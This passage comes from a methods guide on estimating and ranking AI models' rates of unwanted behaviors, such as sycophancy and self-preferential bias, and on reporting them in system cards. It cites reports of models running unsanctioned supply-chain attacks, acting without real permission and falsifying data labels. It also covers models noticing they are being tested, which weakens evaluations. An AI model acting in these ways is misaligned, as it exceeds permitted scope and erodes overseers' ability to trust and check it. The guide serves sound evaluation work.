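Overlap also doesn't sort models into clear groups, because one model's interval can overlap those of two others that don't overlap each other. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) lets models with overlapping 95% intervals share a rank, which leaves up to 11 distinct ranks on one math test and up to 14 on two others. Shared ranks show that the order is uncertain, but it is unclear which models should share a rank when only some of their intervals overlap.

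*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 39 models and used the overlap between their intervals to check how reliable the ranking was. For summarizing documents, seven of the 38 pairs of neighboring models had intervals that didn't overlap, and the leading model's interval overlapped no other. For answering questions, only two neighboring pairs had separate intervals, and the leader's interval overlapped those of 15 other models. A direct test of the differences might have made that top group of 16 smaller, but Dalerci and colleagues are right to conclude that readers should treat the question-answering results as broad tiers.

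### Intervals for ranks

A rank interval gives all the positions a model could plausibly occupy. If rank 1 is the lowest elicitation rate, a model's interval runs from

1 + (number of models with a significantly lower rate)

to

(number of models) − (number of models with a significantly higher rate)

Neuhof and Benjamini applied this method to votes on the answers of 45 chat models. The model in 11th place had a rank interval from 9 to 20, while the leader's interval contained only rank 1. About half of the intervals matched the ones the leaderboard's operator reports, and the rest were wider.

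The tester has to decide whether each interval should have a 95% chance of containing its own model's true rank, or whether there should be a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct at once. Intervals of the second type, called simultaneous, are wider, but they remain valid when a reader picks out a model after seeing the results. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) explains that the models whose simultaneous intervals include first place form a 95% confidence set for the best model.

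If all the models ran on the same scenarios, the tester can compute simultaneous intervals by resampling:

1. Compute each model's rate, and the difference and paired standard error for every pair.
2. Draw scenarios at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the models' results for a scenario together, and draw variants of one base scenario as a group.
3. For every pair, compute the difference in the resampled set, subtract the original difference, and divide by the standard error from step 1. Record the largest result, ignoring signs.
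4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. Call the value that 95% of the recorded results don't exceed c.
5. Treat two models as different if their original difference is more than c standard errors.
6. Count the significantly lower and higher models, and calculate each rank interval.

Subtracting the original difference in step 3 leaves only chance variation, so c shows how large the largest of all the differences can get by chance. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) takes the same kind of threshold from a formula for independent, normally distributed estimates. For 16 models tested on separate scenarios, that formula gives c = 3.4. Resampling also works when the models are tested on the same scenarios, which makes their results correlated.

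Suppose that five models ran on 300 shared scenarios, every difference has a standard error of 0.03, and c is 2.7. Two models then differ significantly if their rates are more than 0.081 apart:

| Model | Rate | Significantly lower | Significantly higher | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.22 | None | N, P, Q | 1 to 2 |
| M | 0.27 | None | P, Q | 1 to 3 |
| N | 0.33 | L | Q | 2 to 4 |
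| P | 0.36 | L, M | Q | 3 to 4 |
| Q | 0.50 | L, M, N, P | None | 5 |

Either L or M could have the lowest true rate, while Q clearly has the highest. The tester can also report groups of models whose rates are too close to distinguish with the data: L and M, M and N, and N and P, with Q in a group of its own. M and N each belong to two groups because no model from L to P is clearly separated from the next.

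Intervals made by ranking the models in every resampled set and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks are unreliable when models are tied. If five models have the same true rate, each could hold any of the five ranks, but resampling tends to repeat the accidental order in the original data. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) reports a similar problem with another simulation method, which reached its stated confidence only when the true differences were large.

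The six steps also work less well at rates near 0. If two models never show the behavior, their difference has a standard error of 0, and resampling can't produce positives that the data don't contain. At such rates, the tester can instead use McNemar's test for each pair, apply Holm's correction to the p-values and count the significant differences in the same way.

The meaning of the intervals depends on what the tester resamples. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranks 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When each answer counted as an independent observation, every model's interval contained exactly one rank. The intervals widened when each subject counted as one observation, and three models could have ranked fourth. Only the wider intervals apply to new subjects. Likewise, a Bloom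 user who wants a ranking that holds for new scenarios should resample scenarios, not repeated runs of the same ones.

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also tested whether models differed by more than two percentage points, and many of the intervals that had covered a single rank widened and overlapped. For elicitation rates, this margin could be the equivalence bound described earlier, perhaps 0.05.

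### Whether the order survives other settings

A rank interval covers chance variation under one seed configuration. To find out whether the order depends on the configuration, the tester has to change the settings and rank the models again. In the study of self-preferential bias mentioned earlier, Gupta and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. For m rankings of n models, the formula for Kendall's W, their measure of agreement, is

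W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

where S is found by adding up each model's ranks, subtracting the average total from each total, and summing the squares. Here is an invented example with four settings, where rank 4 means the least bias:

| Setting | Model R | Model T | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
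| Total | 11 | 8 | 7 | 14 |

The average total is 10, so S = 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 and W = 360/960 = 0.375. Model V has the least bias in three of the four settings, but W is low because the other models change rank from one setting to the next.

The W values for the Claude models, given earlier, came from these settings:

| What varied | Settings | W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
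| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the least bias in nearly all settings. The order of the other three models changed, especially with the evaluator's reasoning effort, and Sonnet 4 was particularly sensitive to it.

The p-values test whether the rankings agree more than random orders would. A p-value of 0.02 is evidence of some agreement, but it doesn't show that the ranking is stable. A single model that always comes last can be enough to produce a low p-value. If Sonnet 4.5 came last for all five numbers of examples and the other three models had no consistent order, W would still be 0.60, with a p-value of 0.03.

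If Sonnet 4.5 came last for every number of examples and every conversation length, W for the other three models is only about 0.16 across numbers of examples and 0.06 across conversation lengths. (As explained earlier, Sonnet 4.5 can't have come last at every level of reasoning effort.) The study therefore supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but it provides little evidence about the order of the others.

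A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that reasoning effort changes the order, either. The test has little power with four models and four settings, and models with similar rates will swap places by chance. W also ignores the size of the gaps, so a swap between rates of 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as one between 0.30 and 0.70. A tester can measure the effect of chance by repeating one setting several times and computing W for the repeats. If W for the repeats is no higher than W across settings, there is no sign that the settings matter. The tester should also report the difference between each pair of models in each setting, with an interval, so readers can see which differences really reversed.

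Dalerci and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 15 models three versions of a summarization prompt. Models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, mostly in the middle, where a score change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to shift a model several places. The top and bottom groups stayed apart with all three prompts. Some models can move many places even when two rankings are highly correlated. When the researchers ranked all 39 models on question answering with and without their own datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88, but 16 models moved by five places or more.

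### The comparison with a system card

Researchers can also check a ranking against one from a different method. Anthropic had already measured self-preferential bias for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts that imitated that evaluation, ran three suites of 50 rollouts for each of the four Claude models, and got the same ranking as the system card.

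The absolute figures differed because the system card reports how much more often a model chooses an option when it is labeled as the model's own, while Bloom reports how often the model chooses the labeled option in total. Suppose a model picks a poem 30% of the time without a label and 45% of the time when the poem is labeled as its own. Bloom would report 0.45, while the system card would report an increase of 15 percentage points. Another model might pick the poem 40% of the time without the label and 45% with it. Bloom would give both models the same rate, although the label affects the first model three times as much.

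A random order of four models would match the system card's only 1 time in 24 (about 4%), so the agreement probably isn't luck. But it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Bloom's examples copied the system card's approach. The order may also partly reflect how often models decline to judge, not just how impartial they are. Gupta and colleagues found that when more reasoning reduced bias, it did so because models increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge their own option. A model that declines has a lower rate than one that judges fairly and sometimes picks its own work.

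### How hard the evaluator searches

A 2026 study that searched harder for each behavior found a different order of safety among the models it tested. The order can change even if the models stay the same and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one model always shows a behavior in 10% of the scenarios and never in the others, while another shows it 8% of the time in every scenario. With one try per scenario, their rates are 0.10 and 0.08. If the evaluator gets ten tries per scenario and needs only one to succeed, the first model stays at 0.10 and the second rises to 1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57.

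Both rankings are valid, because the two rates measure different things. If possible, the tester should rank the models at more than one level of effort.

### Combining behaviors into one score

If you rank models by their average rate across several behaviors, the order depends on how you weight the behaviors. Suppose model X has a rate of 0.40 for delusional sycophancy and 0.10 for self-preservation, while model Y has 0.20 and 0.25. With equal weights, X averages 0.25 and Y 0.225, so Y looks safer. If self-preservation counts twice as much, X averages 0.20 and Y 0.23, so X looks safer.

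Weighting the behaviors equally also needs a justification, because it means that one more conversation that feeds a delusion counts as much as one more attempt to resist shutdown. It also puts all the rates on the same scale, even though each depends on how provocative its scenarios are. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.13 over Bloom's four behaviors, and about 80% of that comes from its rate of 0.43 for self-preferential bias, the only one of the four for which a neutral model might not score zero.

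Weights can also change how certain a ranking looks. *MÖVE* weights every dataset equally. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted datasets by size instead, the top group for question answering shrank from 16 models to four. They explain that they kept equal weights because the small datasets better represent the work of German public offices, so readers can judge that choice.

Four behaviors are also too few to predict how a model would rank on a fifth. Neuhof and Benjamini combine rank intervals from several tasks into a range for a new task. With four tasks, the widest range their method can compute from the data runs from the lowest to the highest end of the four intervals. If those are 95% intervals, the method guarantees only that the range will contain the new rank at least 55% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that all the tasks are random draws from the same population, which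 isn't true of four behaviors that researchers picked for their importance. It's therefore better to report rates and rank intervals separately for each behavior, and to add a combined score only for a decision that determines how much each behavior should count, such as choosing a model for a service where sycophancy is the main risk.

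## Writing the report: a worked example and current practice

Suppose a tester has run three target models, A, B and C, on the same three sets of 100 scenarios for delusional sycophancy, with one rollout per scenario. These are the numbers of rollouts with a behavior presence score of at least 7:

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 9 | 36 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
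| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### From counts to rates and differences

Dividing each total by 300 gives rates of 0.12, 0.21 and 0. The standard deviation across the three suites is 0.030 for A, 0.036 for B and 0 for C.

Before pooling the suites, the tester should check that they don't vary more than chance predicts. The binomial standard error for a suite of 100 is 0.032 at A's rate and 0.041 at B's, slightly more than the observed spread in both cases. The X² statistic adds up to 3.3 over the two models, with four degrees of freedom, so there is no sign of extra variation. Two models are too few to rule it out, but no set seems to have been unusually provocative either: set 2 gave A its highest count and B its lowest. The tester can therefore pool the suites and use Wilson's interval:

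| Model | Positive rollouts | Rate | Standard deviation across suites | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36/300 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.088–0.162 |
| B | 63/300 | 0.21 | 0.036 | 0.168–0.260 |
| C | 0/300 | 0.00 | 0 | 0–0.013 |

B's rate is 0.09 higher than A's. The models ran on the same scenarios, so the tester can pair their outcomes by scenario. Both models showed the behavior in 24 scenarios, only B in 39, only A in 12, and neither in 225. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these pairs, is 0.044 to 0.136. If the models had run on separate scenarios, the interval would be 0.031 to 0.149, and the tester would have needed about 500 rollouts per model to make it as narrow as the paired one.

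Pairing makes no difference to the comparisons with C, which has no positives to share with the other models. Newcombe's method suits these because one rate is 0:

| Difference | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.09 | 0.044–0.136 |
| A − C | 0.12 | 0.086–0.162 |
| B − C | 0.21 | 0.166–0.260 |

All three differences remain significant after Holm's correction, so each model's rank interval contains a single rank.

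### The judge correction and model C

Suppose the judge was checked against the labeled set from the earlier example, where it flagged 45 of 50 positives (TPR 0.90) and 3 of 100 negatives (FPR 0.03). The corrected rates are then 0.103 for A, 0.207 for B and −0.034 for C.

Replacing the negative rate with 0 would hide useful information about the judge. With an FPR of 0.03, the judge should have flagged about nine of C's 300 rollouts even if C never showed the behavior. The probability of no flags would be 0.97^300, or about 1 in 10,000. The judge's FPR on C's transcripts is therefore almost certainly lower than 0.03, and probably below 0.01. Perhaps C contradicts deluded users plainly, while the labeled negatives include many polite evasions that are harder to judge.

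The FPR could also be lower than 0.03 for all three models, since the estimate is based on only three false alarms. Either way, the common correction was wrong for C, and the tester has no good reason to trust it for the other two. If the FPR were 0.01 for A and 0.06 for B, the corrected rates would be 0.124 and 0.179, a difference of 0.055, which is about half of the 0.103 that the common correction gives.

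The main table should therefore show the uncorrected rates, with the labeling results next to them. The best next step is to have people read all 99 flagged transcripts and a random 100 of the unflagged ones from each model. This would also show whether the judge misses some form of sycophancy that only C exhibits.

### The caption and the methods note

The caption should contain what readers need to interpret the numbers. For the table of rates, it could read:

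> These are June 2026 elicitation rates for delusional sycophancy in three models. The rate is the share of rollouts that scored at least 7 out of 10 for behavior presence. Each model ran once on the same 300 scenarios, which were generated in three separate sets of 100. Intervals are 95% Wilson intervals for the pooled rate. The standard deviation describes how much the rate varies between sets and is not a standard error. Rates are not corrected for judge errors (see methods note).

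The methods note contains what readers need to repeat or challenge the test. The details here are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seed configuration | Version 3 of the file, available with all 300 scenarios; five turns, no tools, one try per scenario |
| Target models | A, version of March 12, 2026; B, version of April 2; C, version of May 20; all run on June 8–10 without reasoning |
| Evaluator and judge | Exact version of each model, with its prompts and settings |
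| Threshold and sample size | 7 out of 10 and 300 rollouts per model, both fixed before the first run |
| Exclusions | None; five of 900 rollouts crashed, and the tester reran them before judging |
| Early stops | The evaluator ended 6 conversations early with A, 5 with B and 11 with C |
| Expressed awareness of a test | 4 rollouts for A, 2 for B, 31 for C |
| Judge validation | Two people labeled 150 transcripts from an earlier suite without seeing the scores; the judge flagged 45 of 50 positives and 3 of 100 negatives; its FPR appears lower on C |
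| Paired results | A and B: 24 both, 39 only B, 12 only A, 225 neither |

The sample size needs an explanation if the tester used the results to decide when to stop. Someone who tests for a difference after each of three equal suites, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does less harm, but readers still need to know the rule. Using results to decide when to stop may become more common, because UK AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

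The tester should also publish a file with one row per rollout, giving the scenario, set, target model, score, number of turns and reason for stopping. Readers can then try another threshold, apply their own exclusions or compare any pair of models.

### What a poor caption leaves out

Here is a caption for a chart of the same three rates, with bars of 0.030 for A and 0.036 for B and none for C:

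> Sycophancy rates for three frontier models. Error bars show variation across runs. Lower is better.

Nothing in it is false, but readers can't recover the following:

| Missing item | What readers can't work out |
|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | Whether C's true rate could be as high as 10% (0 of 30) or only 1% (0 of 300) |
| Meaning of the bars | Whether A's 95% interval is 0.06–0.18 (if the bar is a standard error) or 0.09–0.15 (if it is already a 95% interval) |
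| New or repeated scenarios | Whether the bars include differences between scenarios |
| Shared scenarios and paired results | How precise the difference between A and B is |
| Threshold | Whether a mildly accommodating reply counts |
| Judge validation | Whether most positives are real; with an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.90, about 29 of A's 36 would be false alarms |
| Seed configuration | What kind of sycophancy the scenarios tested |
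| Model versions and dates | Whether the rates apply to the models now on sale |

Readers need the paired counts to calculate the paired interval, even if they know the totals and that both models were tested on the same scenarios. If all 36 of A's positives were in scenarios where B also showed the behavior, the interval for the difference would be 0.058 to 0.122. If none were, it would be 0.026 to 0.154.

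### What reports from 2026 include

The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. It covers OpenAI's own tests, which mostly compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and tests by outside organizations, including UK AISI and Apollo Research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a further result, published by UK AISI on September 28, on attacks outside the permitted scope of a simulated security test. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes the main method used in Anthropic's system cards.

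A dash in the table means that the text describing the result doesn't include that item. For the September 28 test, that text is the news report.

| Result | Runs | Interval | Judge | Shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simulated coding work: 34 serious flags for Astra, 73 for Sol | 54,218 per model | – | OpenAI's monitor | Yes |
| OpenAI, office and browser tasks: 3.4% for Astra, 18.8% for Sol | – | – | – | – |
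| Apollo Research, falsified data labels: 17 runs for Astra, 36 for Sol | 10,000 and 100 | – | – | Same task |
| UK AISI in OpenAI's card, out-of-scope attacks by Astra: 60 runs, or 2 with stricter instructions | 499 and 500 | – | – | – |
| UK AISI, September 28, out-of-scope attacks: 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol, none for GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, behavioral audit | 2,300 per model | – | A separate AI model | Apparently, from about 1,150 descriptions |

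Readers can compute intervals themselves when a report gives counts. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI replayed past tasks of its employees and had each model produce the next turn. A monitor rated that turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI reports 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for Astra. Astra received 34 of the two models' 107 flags, a share of 0.32 with a Wilson interval from 0.24 to 0.41. Both models ran the same number of tasks, so if the flags are independent, this interval corresponds to a reduction of between 30% and 69%.

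The size of the reduction also depends on the severity threshold. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a reduction of only 30%. At severity 3, the monitor's errors could affect the result more than chance does. If its false positive rate were 0.05%, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, and the true count would have fallen from roughly 46 to 7, a reduction of 85%. People could check for false flags by reading the 107 flagged transcripts.

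OpenAI's comparison accounted well for the models' awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, so that both were still compared on the same scenarios, and found about 57% fewer serious flags. It also gave Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

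The office and browser tasks are harder to interpret because their table gives percentages without the number of rollouts. It lists 0.0% for destructive actions by Astra, but the true rate could still be 3% if there were 100 rollouts, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. For misleading statements in coding tasks, the text reports only that Sol's rate was four times Astra's, which could mean 40% and 10% or 0.4% and 0.1%. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, but it leaves them out of other tables.

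### Counts from outside testers

Apollo Research's counts show that two models can be compared without equal numbers of runs. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (Wilson interval 0.11% to 0.27%), and Sol did so in 36 of 100 (27% to 46%). The 100 runs of Sol are enough because the difference is so large, but measuring Astra's low rate required the 10,000. In 20,000 control runs with prompts that explained the harm of inaccurate data, Astra falsified no labels, so its true rate with those prompts is probably below 0.015%.

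These intervals cover only chance variation on one simulated task. Across its tests, Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. More developers should print a statement like this next to a low rate.

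UK AISI's two results for Astra show why each percentage needs its own denominator. In OpenAI's card, the behavior occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, Wilson interval 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. More explicit instructions reduced it to 2 of 500 (interval 0.1% to 1.4%). But the September 28 figure for Astra is 29.2%, more than twice the 12.0%. The two results may differ in scenarios, instructions or what counted as an attack. The denominator of the 29.2% can't be 499, and a table that put Astra's 12.0% next to Sol's 6.3% could be comparing different tests.

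Without the number of runs, it's also unclear how well the September test separates the two older models. With 50 runs per model, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%, almost the same as the 6.3% measured for Sol. With 500 runs, the upper limit would be 0.6%. Help Net Security does report the limitation that UK AISI considers most important, which is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

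Percentages within a group of runs also need a stated denominator. According to OpenAI's card, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The second figure means 27 in 100 runs if it is a share of all the runs examined, but about 22 in 100 if it is a share of only those where Astra tried to ask.

When an exercise covers several models and networks, the report should also give the counts for each model and network, because a total can be too coarse. In the exercise that led to an incident report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks for a total of 122 runs, or about 17 per model on average. A model with no unsanctioned action in 17 runs could still have a true rate of about 16%.

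UK AISI's results on a harder simulated network are a better example of how to report exclusions, although they measure ability instead of behavior. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model completed all 12 runs and the older one completed 11 of 12, with the remaining run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem. Readers who would rather count that run as a failure can calculate 11/12 = 0.92. The researchers also disclosed that a setup error gave both models more initial access than intended, so the results apply to an easier test than planned.

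### Rankings in Anthropic's system cards

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarizes the behavioral audit by ranking Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. The audit has about 30 measures, so comparing a new model with three older ones involves about 90 comparisons. Even if the models didn't differ, we would expect four or five of those to be significant at the 5% level by chance. A consistent lead across most measures is better evidence than a few large gaps, but readers need the intervals for each measure to tell which of the two the audit found.

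The number of sessions can also make an elicitation rate look more precise than it is. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, an average of two per description. If two sessions from the same description had the correlation of 0.64 used in earlier examples, the 2,300 sessions would provide about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The real correlation may be lower, because the investigator model, which plays the evaluator's role, can develop the same description differently in each session. It can also rewind and restart conversations, so one session may contain several attempts to elicit a behavior.

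*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. A developer could address the objection by publishing an outside judge's scores next to its own.

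### Versions and dates

A system card can change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's several times in September 2026. It corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had affected, updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added an appendix with Astra's results on the updated evaluations. OpenAI also warns that comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Anyone who quotes a rate from the card should therefore give the revision date as well as the evaluation's name.

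The date the tester wrote the scenarios is also worth recording. OpenAI states that, after Astra had finished training, it constructed two of its tests of whether models respect restrictions. Those scenarios can't have leaked into Astra's training data, although they could leak into a successor's. OpenAI has already released one successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card as finding similar performance on most alignment evaluations but more signs of evaluation awareness. A reader comparing the two models would need both the elicitation rate and the rate of evaluation awareness for each.

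### Published guidance

In the methods note, a tester can cite Gupta and colleagues for the seed configuration, Chouldechova and colleagues for the estimand and the judge's performance on each target model, and the NIST draft and the conference checklist for intervals and error bars.

Government guidance is still developing. According to AISI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice. The network's document on automated evaluation doesn't cover elicitation rates, but a tester who uses it anyway should list which of its recommendations they followed.
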